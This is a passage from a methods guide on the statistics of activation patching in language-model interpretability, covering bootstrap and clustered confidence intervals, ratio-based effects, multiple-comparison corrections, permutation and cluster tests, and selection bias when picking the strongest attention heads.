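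In simulations with samples of 2 to 20 observations, Owen's *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) found that BCa intervals are short but often fall far below the nominal coverage, while studentized intervals come much closer to it but are long and highly variable. With count data, studentized intervals can even be infinitely long, because a resample may consist of one value repeated and so have a standard error of zero. To avoid this, Owen proposes giving every observation a random positive weight instead of drawing with replacement. *Bootstrap confidence intervals* (2024) compared five methods and also found that the studentized interval had the best coverage and was clearly the longest, though both differences shrank in larger samples.

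In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), the plain t interval covered the mean significantly more often than the percentile and BCa intervals in every test with 10 observations. Its advantage over BCa was significant in only some tests with 25 or 50 observations and in none with more. The data were image segmentation scores rather than patching effects, but the task of estimating a mean from a small sample is the same. For the average effect over fewer than about 50 independent pairs, the t interval is a sensible default, and a studentized interval is a useful check when a few pairs have much larger effects than the rest.

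### What few prompts cannot show

Intervals fail badly for a component that matters on only 5% of prompts, like the one in the previous section. If its effect on those prompts is 2 logits, its mean effect is 0.1, but 60% of random samples of ten pairs include none of those prompts. All ten effects are then zero, so every resample has a mean of zero and each of the four intervals shrinks to the single point 0. The nominal 95% interval therefore covers the true mean in at most 40% of experiments.

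Skewness, the lopsidedness of a distribution, gives a rough idea of how many pairs the t interval needs. Owen quotes a simulation-based rule from Boos and Hughes-Oliver that a 95% t interval covers the mean at least 94% of the time if n is at least (5.66 × skewness)². The ten effects above have a skewness of about 0.67, so they would need 15 pairs. The component that acts on 5% of prompts has a skewness of 4.1 and would need about 550. The rule is lenient because it counts only the total error, and Owen also cites a stricter standard that limits the error in each tail separately. For an exponential distribution, which has a skewness of 2, the rule requires 129 observations and the stricter standard requires 4,815. Small samples also give poor estimates of skewness, so the rule may not reveal that a sample is too small.

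Some studies report a proportion instead of a mean, such as the share of prompts on which a patch flips the model's answer. If the patch flips the answer on all ten prompts in a sample, every resample also has ten flips, and the bootstrap interval is 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives 72% to 100%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that the percentile bootstrap has substantial coverage problems for proportions. The BCa bootstrap became reliable with more than 50 observations and a true proportion below 90%. Adding one invented success and one invented failure before resampling gave acceptable coverage at every sample size and proportion in the simulations.

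Intervals with guaranteed coverage exist for scores with known limits, but they are wide. If the score is the probability of the right answer, each effect lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality uses only those limits, so with 100 pairs it gives an interval of ±0.27 however little the effects vary. With the same 100 pairs, a t interval would be ±0.04 if the effects had a standard deviation of 0.2. Logit differences have no limits, and Owen cites a theorem of Bahadur and Savage that rules out any useful interval with guaranteed coverage for such scores unless the researcher assumes something about the distribution. If a program generates the prompts, running a few hundred pairs is usually easier than choosing between methods for ten.

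### Resampling a whole heatmap

For a heatmap, the saved effects form a table with one row per prompt pair and one column per cell. The researcher draws rows and recomputes every column's mean from those same rows. Drawing separately for each cell would give the same individual intervals but lose the correlations between cells.

Resampling whole rows rather than each cell separately matters when a claim involves two cells. In the previous section's example, heads A and B had average effects of 0.50 and 0.45 over 57 pairs, each with a standard deviation of 0.30 and a correlation of 0.9. Resampling whole rows gives a difference of 0.05 ± 0.035. If the researcher resampled the heads separately, ignoring their correlation, the interval would be 0.05 ± 0.11, which includes zero and so would not show that A matters more.

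Resampling whole rows also shows how uncertain a ranking is. In each resample, the researcher ranks all the heads by their recomputed means and records the top five. A head that appears there in 98% of resamples has a secure place, while one that appears in 55% is probably one of several heads with nearly equal means. These percentages measure stability under resampling, not the probability that a head is truly in the top five. Each cell's 95% interval has its own chance of missing the true value, so intervals meant to hold for all the cells at once have to be wider, as the next section explains. A later section covers the larger task of running a complete circuit-finding method on each resample.

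The calculation takes little compute. For 500 pairs and 144 heads, the table of effects has 72,000 numbers, and 10,000 resamples require only one matrix multiplication, of a 10,000 × 500 table of counts by the table of effects.

### Comparing two methods on the same prompts

Pairing applies to methods as well as heads. When two methods run on the same prompts, a hard prompt tends to raise both errors, so the researcher should draw prompts and keep both methods' errors for each prompt.

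Zhang and colleagues tested a second version of GUIDED-AP, which corrects attribution patching within a single prompt by measuring 64 randomly chosen neurons exactly. They compared it with exact patching of the neurons with the largest estimates, given the same running time. The test used 100 groups of prompts for each task, three layers of Gemma-2-9B and three random choices of the 64 neurons. That makes 900 error measurements per task but only 100 independent units, because the layers and random choices reuse the same prompts. To compute confidence intervals, they averaged over the random choices and layers within each group, then resampled the groups 20,000 times. On factual completion, the correction lowered the error by 26.2%, with an interval of 23.5% to 28.9%.

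Zhang and colleagues' intervals for the correction that carries over from one set of prompts to another are less reliable. That part of the study made 360 comparisons, and they widened each interval to allow for all of them. Each endpoint then cuts off only 0.007% of the resamples, or about 1.4 of the 20,000, so it depends almost entirely on the one or two most extreme draws. Meeting Hesterberg's standard of a tail within 10% of its target size would take about 5.5 million resamples. They also kept the fitted corrections fixed during resampling, so the intervals reflect the choice of evaluation prompts but not the choice of the 50 groups of calibration prompts.

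### Resampling templates

The design effect from the previous section applies to the bootstrap too. When prompts share templates, the researcher should resample templates instead of individual prompts. This method is called the clustered bootstrap. With 15 templates and 20 prompts from each, every resample draws 15 templates with replacement and keeps all 20 effects from each, counting a template as many times as it was drawn.

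In the pilot data from the previous section, effects within a template had a standard deviation of 0.5, and the 15 template averages had a standard deviation of 0.35. Treating all 300 prompts as independent gives a standard error of about 0.035 and an interval of ±0.07. Using the template averages gives a standard error of 0.35/√15, or 0.09, and a t interval of ±0.19. A researcher who resamples templates need not also resample prompts within each one, because the scatter of the template averages already includes the error from having only 20 prompts per template. Since the sample size is now effectively 15, a t interval on the template averages is again safer than a percentile interval.

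The number of units to resample depends on what counts as a separate template. The IOI dataset in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) has 14 templates, but they are 7 sentence patterns, each with the two names in either order. If name order matters less than sentence pattern, 7 is the more appropriate number of units. Wu and colleagues also found that, on subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small uses nearly separate sets of edges for some groups of templates. Differences that large would make resampling templates essential for any claim about the task as a whole.

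For a claim about only these 15 templates, the bootstrap instead resamples prompts within each template and keeps every template in every resample. This requires more than a few prompts per template, because with m prompts in each, the bootstrap standard error is √((m − 1)/m) times the correct value. That ratio is 0.97 for 20 prompts and 0.71 for 2. Hesterberg describes the same problem in a survey with two people in each stratum.

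### Effects expressed as ratios

A normalised effect divides what a patch restores by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Averaging these ratios over prompt pairs can give a very different result from dividing the mean restored effect by the mean gap. Suppose patching a component restores 0.5 logits on a pair with a gap of 0.1, and 2 logits on a pair with a gap of 4. The recoveries are 5 and 0.5, so the mean of the ratios is 2.75, while the ratio of the means is 2.5/4.1, or 0.61. The mean of the ratios suggests that the component restores nearly three times the whole behaviour, but it restores more than the full gap only on the first pair, where the gap is very small.

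The ratio of means weights each pair by the size of its gap. The mean of ratios gives each pair equal weight, however small its gap. A slightly larger invented example shows what this does to the uncertainty:

| Pair | Restored | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 6.0 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 0.41 |

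The mean of the ratios is 1.22 with a standard error of 0.76, and almost all of that error comes from pair 4. A bootstrap of this mean is mostly a record of how often pair 4 was drawn. The resampled mean is typically about 0.47 when pair 4 is absent, 1.22 when it appears once and 1.98 when it appears twice. The ratio of the means is 11/22, or 0.50. An approximate formula for its standard error uses the residuals, restored − R × gap, where R is the ratio of the means:

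SE(R) ≈ standard deviation of the residuals / (√n × mean gap)

The residuals here are 0, 0.1, −0.3, 0.45, 0.1 and −0.35, and the standard error is 0.03. To bootstrap R, the researcher resamples whole pairs, so that each restored amount stays with its own gap, then divides the new total restored amount by the new total gap.

The ratio of means can also fail if the average gap is near zero, for example because the model does the task on some prompts and the opposite on others. Hesterberg notes that the bias of a ratio depends strongly on how close the denominator is to zero. Leaving out pairs with a small gap prevents extreme ratios but limits the population to prompts where the model shows the behaviour clearly, so a study that does this should report the cutoff and the number of pairs removed.

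Wu and colleagues studied the same problem for faithfulness, which measures how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour with all other edges fixed at their corrupted activations. They divide the change in the circuit's score between the corrupted and clean prompts by the change in the full model's score. Unfaithfulness is the distance of that ratio from 1. For one subject-verb template in GPT-2 small, most prompts had low unfaithfulness with circuits of about 826 edges, but one prompt reached about 20. Wu and colleagues had found a separate circuit for each prompt, so averaging over unlike prompts did not cause the outlier.

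They found that the extreme values usually occurred where the full model's score hardly changed between the two prompts, which makes the denominator nearly zero. The unnormalised gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. The pattern held across most templates of three tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, though many individual correlations were not significant. For Greater-Than, they excluded the prompts with the strongest behaviour from the test of unnormalised gaps.

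Division by a small number is only part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues also found that when the model's behaviour is weak, the less important edges make up a larger share of the total, so a circuit of fixed size leaves out proportionally more. The relative error on such prompts is real but concerns a small amount of behaviour. They therefore recommend the ratio of sums over prompts, which also matches how circuit-finding methods average edge scores. This ratio suits claims about how much of the behaviour a circuit accounts for in total, but a researcher claiming that the circuit works on every prompt still needs to look at the individual ratios, preferably plotted against the size of the model's own behaviour.

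### Spread, standard error and seeds

A "±" in a patching figure can refer to the standard deviation, the standard error or the half-width of a 95% confidence interval. For the ten effects at the start of this section, these are 0.67, 0.21 and 0.48. Only the last two shrink as the sample grows. Unless the caption names the quantity, readers cannot tell whether a result is noisy or precise.

The meaning of error bars across random seeds depends on what the seed controls. If each seed draws fresh prompts, the standard deviation across seeds estimates the standard error of a single run. If the prompts stay fixed and the seed controls only the noise in the intervention, the bars don't reflect variation from prompt sampling, and for ordinary patching between fixed pairs they have zero length. Seeds that draw subsets of a limited pool fall between these cases. If each seed picks 400 pairs from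 a pool of 500, any two subsets share at least 300 pairs, and the standard deviation across seeds is only about 45% of the standard error of a mean over 400 independent pairs.

### A rule of thumb for precision

One guideline for deciding whether a standard error is small enough comes from *F01 — Bootstrap Stability*, a page on the Mechanistic Validity website, which sets out a framework for judging claims about circuits. The procedure draws 1,000 bootstrap resamples of the prompts, recomputes the circuit's faithfulness on each, and divides the bootstrap standard error by the mean. The guideline sorts this ratio into four bands. The last three columns of the table come from the formulas in the previous section, not from the guideline.

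| Standard error / mean | Guideline's verdict | 95% interval | Pairs at CV 0.5 | Pairs at CV 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | Highly stable | within ±6% | 278 or more | 1,112 or more |
| 0.03 to 0.10 | Acceptable, report an interval | ±6% to ±20% | 25 to 277 | 100 to 1,111 |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | Unstable, add prompts | ±20% to ±39% | 7 to 24 | 25 to 99 |
| Above 0.20 | Unreliable | wider than ±39% | 6 or fewer | 24 or fewer |

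The guideline is plausible, but little else supports it. The page lists no authors and does not derive the cutoffs or test them against data. It is also inconsistent, since the cutoff for a highly stable ratio is 0.05 in the text but 0.03 in the table. Elsewhere the same project describes a different procedure, which uses 100 random subsamples of half the prompts. For a mean, the two procedures are closer than they look, because the standard deviation of half-sample means equals the ordinary standard error of the full sample. But 100 subsamples are too few to estimate the ends of a 95% interval well.

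Dividing by the mean causes the same problem for weak components here as it does in the CV. Head L9H0 has a ratio of 0.17, which counts as unstable, although the measurement is precise enough to show that the head hardly matters. The label also depends on how a researcher expresses the result. A faithfulness of 0.95 with a standard error of 0.02 has a ratio of 0.02, which counts as highly stable. Expressed as a shortfall of 0.05 from perfect faithfulness, the same result has the same standard error but a ratio of 0.4, which counts as unreliable. The bands make sense only for faithfulness scores near 1 and for strong components.

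## Testing every layer and position at once

The Mary and John sentence has 14 tokens, and many tools add a start marker, which makes 15 positions. A heatmap of 12 layers by 15 positions has 180 cells. Suppose a researcher tests every cell and marks each p-value below 0.05. If no cell had a real effect, each would still have a 5% chance of passing, so about nine would pass on average. That average is the same even if the cells are correlated. If they were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 99.99%. Neuroscientists once found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon by testing thousands of points in a scan without correcting for the number of tests.

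Of the 180 tests, 120 are of cells where patching cannot have any effect. GPT-2 small computes the activations at each position from that token and the ones before it. In the swap that Zhang and Nanda use, only the second "John" changes, so the clean and corrupted activations are identical at the ten earlier positions, and patching them at any of the 12 layers does nothing on any prompt. These 120 tests are worth dropping first, because every extra test makes most corrections stricter. Of the 60 that remain, about three would fall below 0.05 by chance.

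### Four corrections applied to ten p-values

Suppose a researcher tests ten heads and gets p-values of 0.0002, 0.004, 0.009, 0.012, 0.03, 0.04 and four above 0.2. Six are below 0.05. The table lists the threshold that each of four standard corrections sets for each of these six.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
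| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| Heads kept | | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and compares every p-value with the result, which is 0.005 for ten tests. The chance of a false positive on any one head without an effect is then at most 0.5%, so the chance of one or more among the ten, called the family-wise error rate, is at most 5%. This bound comes from adding the probabilities, so it holds whether or not the tests are independent.

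Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Here it stops at 0.009, which is above 0.05/8 ≈ 0.0063. Holm never keeps fewer results than Bonferroni, so it is the better default for a finished list of p-values. Bonferroni is still useful for planning sample sizes, because its threshold doesn't depend on the other results.

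The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05/10, then declares the k smallest p-values significant. The fourth p-value passes (0.012 against a threshold of 0.020), while the fifth and sixth fail, so the method keeps four heads. If the sixth had been 0.03 instead of 0.04, it would have passed and the method would have kept all six heads, even though the fifth p-value is above its own threshold.

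Benjamini-Hochberg's guarantee holds for independent tests and some forms of positive correlation. Patching effects may not meet these conditions, since one head may matter more on the prompts where another matters less. The Benjamini-Yekutieli variant allows any dependence but divides every threshold by a number that grows with the number of tests. For ten heads the divisor is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or 2.93, and for 144 heads it is 5.55. In the example, this variant keeps one head, fewer than Bonferroni.

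When a paper names particular heads, as in "L9H9 contributes to this behaviour", a single false positive is a false claim, so the family-wise error rate should be controlled. Controlling the false discovery rate is enough for a list of candidates for further patching, where a few wrong entries are acceptable. But controlling it at 5% limits only the average proportion of false positives over repeated experiments, so a particular list may contain a much larger proportion or none.

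### Which tests to count together

All four corrections depend on which tests the researcher counts as one family, and researchers define it differently. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, removed groups of neurons from image classifiers and applied Benjamini-Hochberg to p-values from every combination of network architecture, grouping method and measure. Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, applied it across the layers of one model at a time. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026), a comparison of language models with brain recordings, corrected over 416 brain regions, but separately for each pair of model layers. Correcting separately for each pair limits the false discoveries within each map of regions, but it doesn't account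 for a reader picking the most striking map out of all of them.

A reasonable family of tests includes every test that could have produced the headline result. To compare methods, Zhang and Nanda patched heads under two kinds of corruption and scored them in three ways, which gives six maps of 144 heads. A researcher who made the same six maps and reported the most interesting head from any of them would have run 864 tests, even if only one map appeared in the paper.

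### What a correction costs in prompts

The section on sample size gave n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × CV² for one test at 80% power. A stricter threshold replaces 1.96 with a larger number of standard errors, z. For 144 heads under Bonferroni, the threshold is 0.05/144 = 0.00035, so z is 3.58.

| Tests | z | Pairs needed | Pairs at CV 1 | Pairs at CV 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1.96 | 7.8 × CV² | 8 | 32 |
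| 144 heads | 3.58 | 19.5 × CV² | 20 | 79 |
| 864 (six maps of 144 heads) | 4.02 | 23.6 × CV² | 24 | 95 |
| 32,491 edges | 4.81 | 31.9 × CV² | 32 | 128 |

Testing all 144 heads in GPT-2 small requires 2.5 times as many prompt pairs as testing one head, and testing every edge requires only 1.6 times as many as testing all the heads. The number of pairs needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of tests, so defining the family of tests broadly adds relatively few pairs.

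The figures rely on the sample mean being normally distributed far into its tails, and 20 pairs are too few to justify that. A t-test over 144 heads needs about 26 pairs when the coefficient of variation is 1 and about 85 when it is 2. Skewed effects make p-values this small even less reliable.

The smallest p-value a resampling method can produce is about one over the number of resamples. Hod and colleagues compared each group of neurons with 19 random groups, so no single group could reach a p-value below 1 in 20. They combined the results for all the groups in a network into one p-value before correcting for multiple comparisons. A patching study that computed a separate resampled p-value for each of 32,491 edges would need at least 650,000 resamples for any edge to fall below the Bonferroni threshold.

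### Sign flips and the maximum statistic

Bonferroni is too strict when cells are correlated, as neighbouring cells in a heatmap usually are. The residual stream at one position changes gradually from layer to layer, so patching it at layer 5 transfers much the same information as patching it at layer 6. If all 12 layers at each position gave identical results, the 60 cells would amount to five separate tests, and the right threshold would be 0.01 instead of 0.0008.

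A permutation test can measure the correlation from the data. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, used one to find the attention heads with which language models follow abstract patterns. The models saw examples of a rule such as "the third word repeats the first" and had to complete a new one. Wessel patched each head in turn on 200 matched prompt pairs and recorded the change in logit difference. With one row per pair and one column per head, the test goes like this:

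1. Average each column to get every head's mean effect.
2. For each pair, toss a coin. If it lands tails, reverse the sign of that pair's effects, for all heads together.
3. Recompute the mean of every head and keep only the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Wessel used 5,000.
5. Take the 95th percentile of the stored maxima as the threshold. Heads whose original mean exceeds it are significant.

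If no head had an effect, positive and negative measured effects of the same size would be equally likely on every pair, so the flipped tables would look like the real one. Only 5% of flipped tables contain any head above the threshold, which limits the family-wise error rate to about 5%. Flipping the signs of whole rows keeps the correlations between heads. If the heads are strongly correlated, the maxima are smaller and the threshold falls automatically.

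At ten examples per prompt, 29 of the 208 heads in Gemma 2-2B were significant. That list combines heads found under two rules, so the chance that it contains a false positive may exceed 5%. Wessel notes that about 90% of heads had effects near zero and that noise mostly determined their order. The method comes from an earlier study of the same task, *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025).

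Wessel compares raw means, so one strong head can raise the threshold for all the others. The strongest head in one part of the circuit raised the logit difference by an average of 9.02. When signs flip at random over 200 pairs, that head's mean has a standard deviation of at least 9.02/√200 = 0.64, so one flipped table in twenty gives it a mean above about 1.05. This pushes the threshold to around 1 logit or higher, and a head with a perfectly consistent effect of 0.5 logits would fail. The researcher can avoid this by setting the significant heads aside and repeating the test on the rest, as Holm does with p-values, or by dividing each mean by its standard error before taking the maximum. Dividing by the standard error scales each head's effect by its own noise, but small, consistent effects can then pass the test. Wessel's version also uses only the largest positive mean, so finding heads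 that hurt the behaviour requires the maximum of the absolute values.

The test assumes that effects are symmetric around zero when the null hypothesis is true. Wessel describes a flip as equivalent to exchanging the two prompts of a pair. For patching this is only approximate, because patching in the other direction is a new run whose effect need not be the exact negative of the first. A flip is exactly equivalent to exchanging the labels "patched" and "unpatched" on the two scores. If the null hypothesis is only that the mean effect is zero, the symmetry can fail. Suppose a patch lowers the score by 0.1 on 95% of prompts and raises it by 1.9 on the other 5%. The population mean is zero, but 36% of samples of 20 pairs contain only the value −0.1, and a two-sided test then finds a highly significant negative effect. The problem fades in samples of several hundred pairs.

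The number of pairs also limits how small the p-value can be. With n pairs there are 2ⁿ sign combinations, so a one-sided p-value cannot fall below 1/2ⁿ. Wessel kept only pairs that the model answered correctly, and in one check on letter sequences only four survived. Four pairs have 16 sign combinations, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625 and no head could be significant at the 5% level. If prompts share templates, the researcher should flip the signs of whole templates, and a one-sided test at 5% then needs at least five templates. Seven sentence patterns have 128 sign combinations, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008.

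### Clusters of neighbouring cells

Neuroscientists have another method that takes advantage of correlated neighbours. The cluster-based permutation test looks for groups of adjacent cells with moderately large effects. *Structure leads and dominates comprehension in naturalistic reading* (2025) applied it to brain recordings from people reading, where the neighbours were successive moments in time. For one position of a patching heatmap, with layers as neighbours, the same recipe would be:

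1. Compute a t-statistic in each layer, the mean effect divided by its standard error.
2. Mark the layers above a cluster-forming threshold, such as the one-tailed 5% point.
3. Join adjacent marked layers into clusters and add up the t-statistics in each, which gives the cluster's mass.
4. Flip the signs of whole rows at random, repeat steps 1 to 3, and store the largest mass. The reading study did this 5,000 times.
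5. Declare a cluster significant if fewer than 5% of the stored masses are at least as large.

Suppose the t-statistics over 100 pairs are 0.3, 0.9, 1.8, 2.3, 2.6, 2.4, 2.0 and 1.1 in layers 0 to 7 and lower after that. No layer reaches 3.2, the one-tailed Bonferroni threshold for 60 cells. Layers 2 to 6 all exceed the cluster-forming threshold of 1.66, so they form a cluster. Its mass, the sum of their t-statistics, is 11.1, which may well be larger than 95% of the masses from flipped data. The cluster test has more power here because five moderate effects in a row are less likely by chance than one. To cover all five positions, the researcher has to store the largest mass across them for each flip.

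A significant cluster supports the claim that patching this position has an effect in at least one layer, with a family-wise error rate of 5%. It doesn't support the claim that the effect starts in layer 2 or that layer 4 matters on its own. *A unified framework for spatially resolved cortical activation analysis* (2026) notes, for brain data, that the test is particularly sensitive to effects that extend over many locations and that its conclusions hold only for clusters. The cluster's boundaries also depend on the cluster-forming threshold, which is arbitrary. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) used a threshold of p = 0.01, which in this example would be a t-statistic of about 2.36 and would shrink the cluster to layers 4 and 5.

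Layers have a natural order, so clustering adjacent layers makes sense. Clustering adjacent positions is more doubtful, since "John" and "gave" sit next to each other but play different roles. Heads within a layer have no natural order, so head 3 is no more similar to head 4 than to head 11. The appropriate test for a map of layers against heads is therefore one based on the maximum statistic.

### When almost every cell is significant

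All these methods guard against declaring an effect where the true effect is zero. In a trained network, a true effect of exactly zero is probably rare outside the cells that are zero by construction, because nearly every head adds something to the residual stream that later layers use, which shifts the output slightly. The trivial but significant effect of head L9H0 from the first section would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 144 heads with about 570 pairs, and after a correction for all 32,491 edges with 1,000 pairs.

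In other kinds of measurement, nearly every component can test as significant even at moderate sample sizes. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) measured how strongly attention heads shift towards a passage in the prompt, over 200 prompts. After correction, 94 of 96 heads were significant, so the study calls the correction uninformative. In the layer of interest, 23 of 24 heads shifted towards the passage, as did 21 and 20 of 24 in two comparison layers. Marín found that models attend more to certain key words when forced to give a correct answer than an incorrect one. The difference was significant in 15 to 39 layers per model, in models with 16 to 40 layers. When Marín patched one layer at a time in two of the models, no group of layers consistently restored the correct answer.

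Neuroscientists make a similar case against hard thresholds. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that a response of exactly zero is unlikely anywhere in the brain's grey matter, and that corrections for thousands of tests hide real effects. In one example, a standard corrected map shows a single active region on the right side of the brain. When they also show the weaker effects in fading colours, a similar response appears on the left. They recommend outlining the significant regions and leaving the rest visible. Patching researchers can easily do the same, since most already publish the full heatmap and need only outline the significant cells.

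Readers usually want to know whether an effect is large enough to matter. To find out, a researcher can choose the smallest effect worth reporting before looking at the data, and then compare each cell's confidence interval with that limit. The limit might be 0.1 logits, which is about 3% of GPT-2 small's usual logit difference on IOI. For the intervals to hold for all 144 heads at once, they should extend 3.58 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96.

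- If the interval lies entirely beyond 0.1 in either direction, the effect is worth reporting. L9H9 qualifies, with an interval of 0.23 to 0.36.
- If it lies entirely between −0.1 and 0.1, the effect is negligible. This applies to L9H0, with an interval of 0.01 to 0.04.
- If it crosses the limit, the data don't settle the matter and the researcher needs more prompts.

More prompts now help show both which effects are large enough to matter and which are negligible, whereas under an ordinary significance test they only add to the list of significant heads. Showing that an effect is negligible takes many prompts, though. For a head with a standard deviation of 0.6 and a true effect of zero, about 850 prompt pairs give an 80% chance that the whole interval falls between −0.1 and 0.1.

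The limit of 0.1 is a judgement, and someone else might choose 0.05 or 0.3. But a reader can see the choice and disagree with it, which is harder with a p-value that depends on the number of prompts. The limit also applies to only one kind of patch, because L9H9's effect is nearly nine times as large under denoising as under noising.

Correcting for multiple comparisons matters most in small samples. With 20 or 30 prompt pairs, noise can easily produce effects of several tenths of a logit in a map of 144 heads, and a correction prevents most of the resulting false positives.

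### The two-standard-deviation rule

Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations away from the mean effect. They used this threshold to avoid judging heatmaps by eye, and did not run a significance test. They computed the standard deviation across the 144 heads, using each head's average effect over 500 prompts, so it measures how much heads differ from one another, not how much a head's effect varies between prompts.

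The rule therefore finds outliers among heads. Its advantage is that adding prompts doesn't make it flag every head, because the spread across heads settles at a fixed value as the sample grows. But it doesn't control false positives. If all 144 effects were normally distributed noise, the rule would still flag six or seven heads on average.

The two-standard-deviation rule also misses heads when many are important. Suppose some heads have equal effects and the rest have none. The important heads lie more than two standard deviations above the mean only if they make up less than a fifth of the total. In a model with 144 heads, the rule would detect all of them if there were 28 and none if there were 29. The IOI circuit has 26 heads, though their effects are far from equal.

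The result also depends on which cells the map contains. Zhang and Nanda applied the rule to every combination of head and position in a small model that completes Python documentation, using 200 prompts. Positions before the corrupted word have effects of exactly zero, and including them shrinks the standard deviation. If 60 cells have a standard deviation of 0.1, adding 120 zeros reduces it to 0.058 and the detection limit from 0.2 to about 0.12.

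One of Zhang and Nanda's examples shows how a real effect can stay inside the limits. Wang and colleagues had identified head L11H10 as one that pushes the model away from the right name. When Zhang and Nanda measured effects as changes in the probability of the right name, the mean over heads was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, so a harmful head needed an effect below −0.027 to be detected. L11H10 had an effect of −0.022 and was missed. The corrupted model gave the right name a probability of only 0.03, so the patch had removed nearly three quarters of it, and no patch could have had an effect below −0.03. The same rule detected the head when they used the logit difference, which has no such floor.

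Every head that Zhang and Nanda detected on IOI belonged to the circuit of Wang and colleagues, but the rule missed two of the three heads that copy the right name to the output. The threshold probably didn't cause the misses, because the same rule found all three heads when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first two names in the sentence instead of the third. A threshold of two standard deviations is adequate for screening a map with a few strong heads, but it can't replace an interval over prompts, since a head may be an outlier in one sample of 30 prompts and not in the next.

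### Why the largest effect is usually too large

Picking the strongest cell from a heatmap also tends to overestimate its effect, because the cell usually ranks first partly because its true effect is large and partly because sampling error raised its estimate. If 144 heads have no effect and their errors are independent, the largest estimate is on average about 2.6 standard errors above zero. With a standard deviation of 0.6 and 50 pairs, that is 0.22 logits. An ordinary 95% interval around this head's estimate would exclude zero in 97% of experiments.

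The bias remains even when the effects are real. Suppose ten heads each have a true effect of 0.30, estimated with a standard error of 0.08. The largest of the ten estimates will average 0.42, about 40% too high. The bias is small only when one head's effect is well ahead of the rest, because that head would come first in almost any sample.

Strict corrections make the exaggeration worse for weak effects. If a head's true effect is two standard errors, its estimate passes the Bonferroni threshold of 3.58 standard errors only about 6% of the time. The estimates that pass average four standard errors, twice the true effect. A study with few prompts and a strict threshold can therefore report only heads with real effects and still overstate most of them.

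Comparisons between groups of heads are subject to the same bias. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, the largest shift in the layer of interest was 4.5 times the median shift in the comparison layers. This ratio is inflated because it uses the largest shift from only one group. The ratio was 1.90 between the two medians and 1.16 between the two largest shifts. The paper reports the ratio of 1.90.

Researchers also select where and how strongly to intervene. Wessel added up the average outputs of the 29 significant heads and inserted the sum into prompts with no examples, which raised accuracy from 1% to 86% on one rule. To choose the layer and strength, Wessel tried five layers and six strengths on 200 prompts per rule. The reported accuracies match those from this search, so they probably come from the same prompts, which could bias them upward. Any bias is likely to be small, because Wessel picked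 a setting that scored slightly below the best for either rule, many settings gave similar results, and the standard error at 86% is only 2.5 percentage points.

### Discovery and confirmation prompts

The simplest remedy is to choose components on one set of prompts and measure them on another. Because the second set played no part in the selection, its sampling error doesn't bias the estimates for the chosen components, and ordinary confidence intervals are valid again. The researcher also has to correct only for the components tested on the second set.

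Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, used this design to study why language models abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. They ranked heads by how many changed answers each one reversed when patched alone. In three models, patching the top eight heads together reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers in held-out cases, pooled over four kinds of hint.

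In one of the three models, Llama-3.1-8B, two of every ten held-out cases had also been used in the selection. This overlap can't account for the result, because even if Llama had the lowest rate, 69%, and the patch reversed every reused case, the rate on the remaining cases would still be 61%. Gupta and colleagues also ran a harder check, selecting heads without using one kind of hint and then testing them on that kind. The heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the changes in the two models they tested.

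The two sets can overlap in less obvious ways than a repeated prompt. In another experiment in the same study, 45 of 120 test items had the same question as an item that Gupta and colleagues had used to construct the intervention. Prompts that share a question, a template or a set of names tend to share their errors, so researchers should assign each group of such prompts entirely to discovery or entirely to confirmation. A confirmation set from the same 15 templates removes the selection bias for those templates, but the chosen heads may still rank highly because of peculiarities of the templates.

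If a program generates the prompts, confirmation takes little compute because it covers few heads. Patching 144 heads on 200 discovery pairs takes 28,800 patched runs, and patching the best eight on 2,000 new pairs takes another 16,000. Patching all 144 heads on 2,000 pairs would take 288,000.

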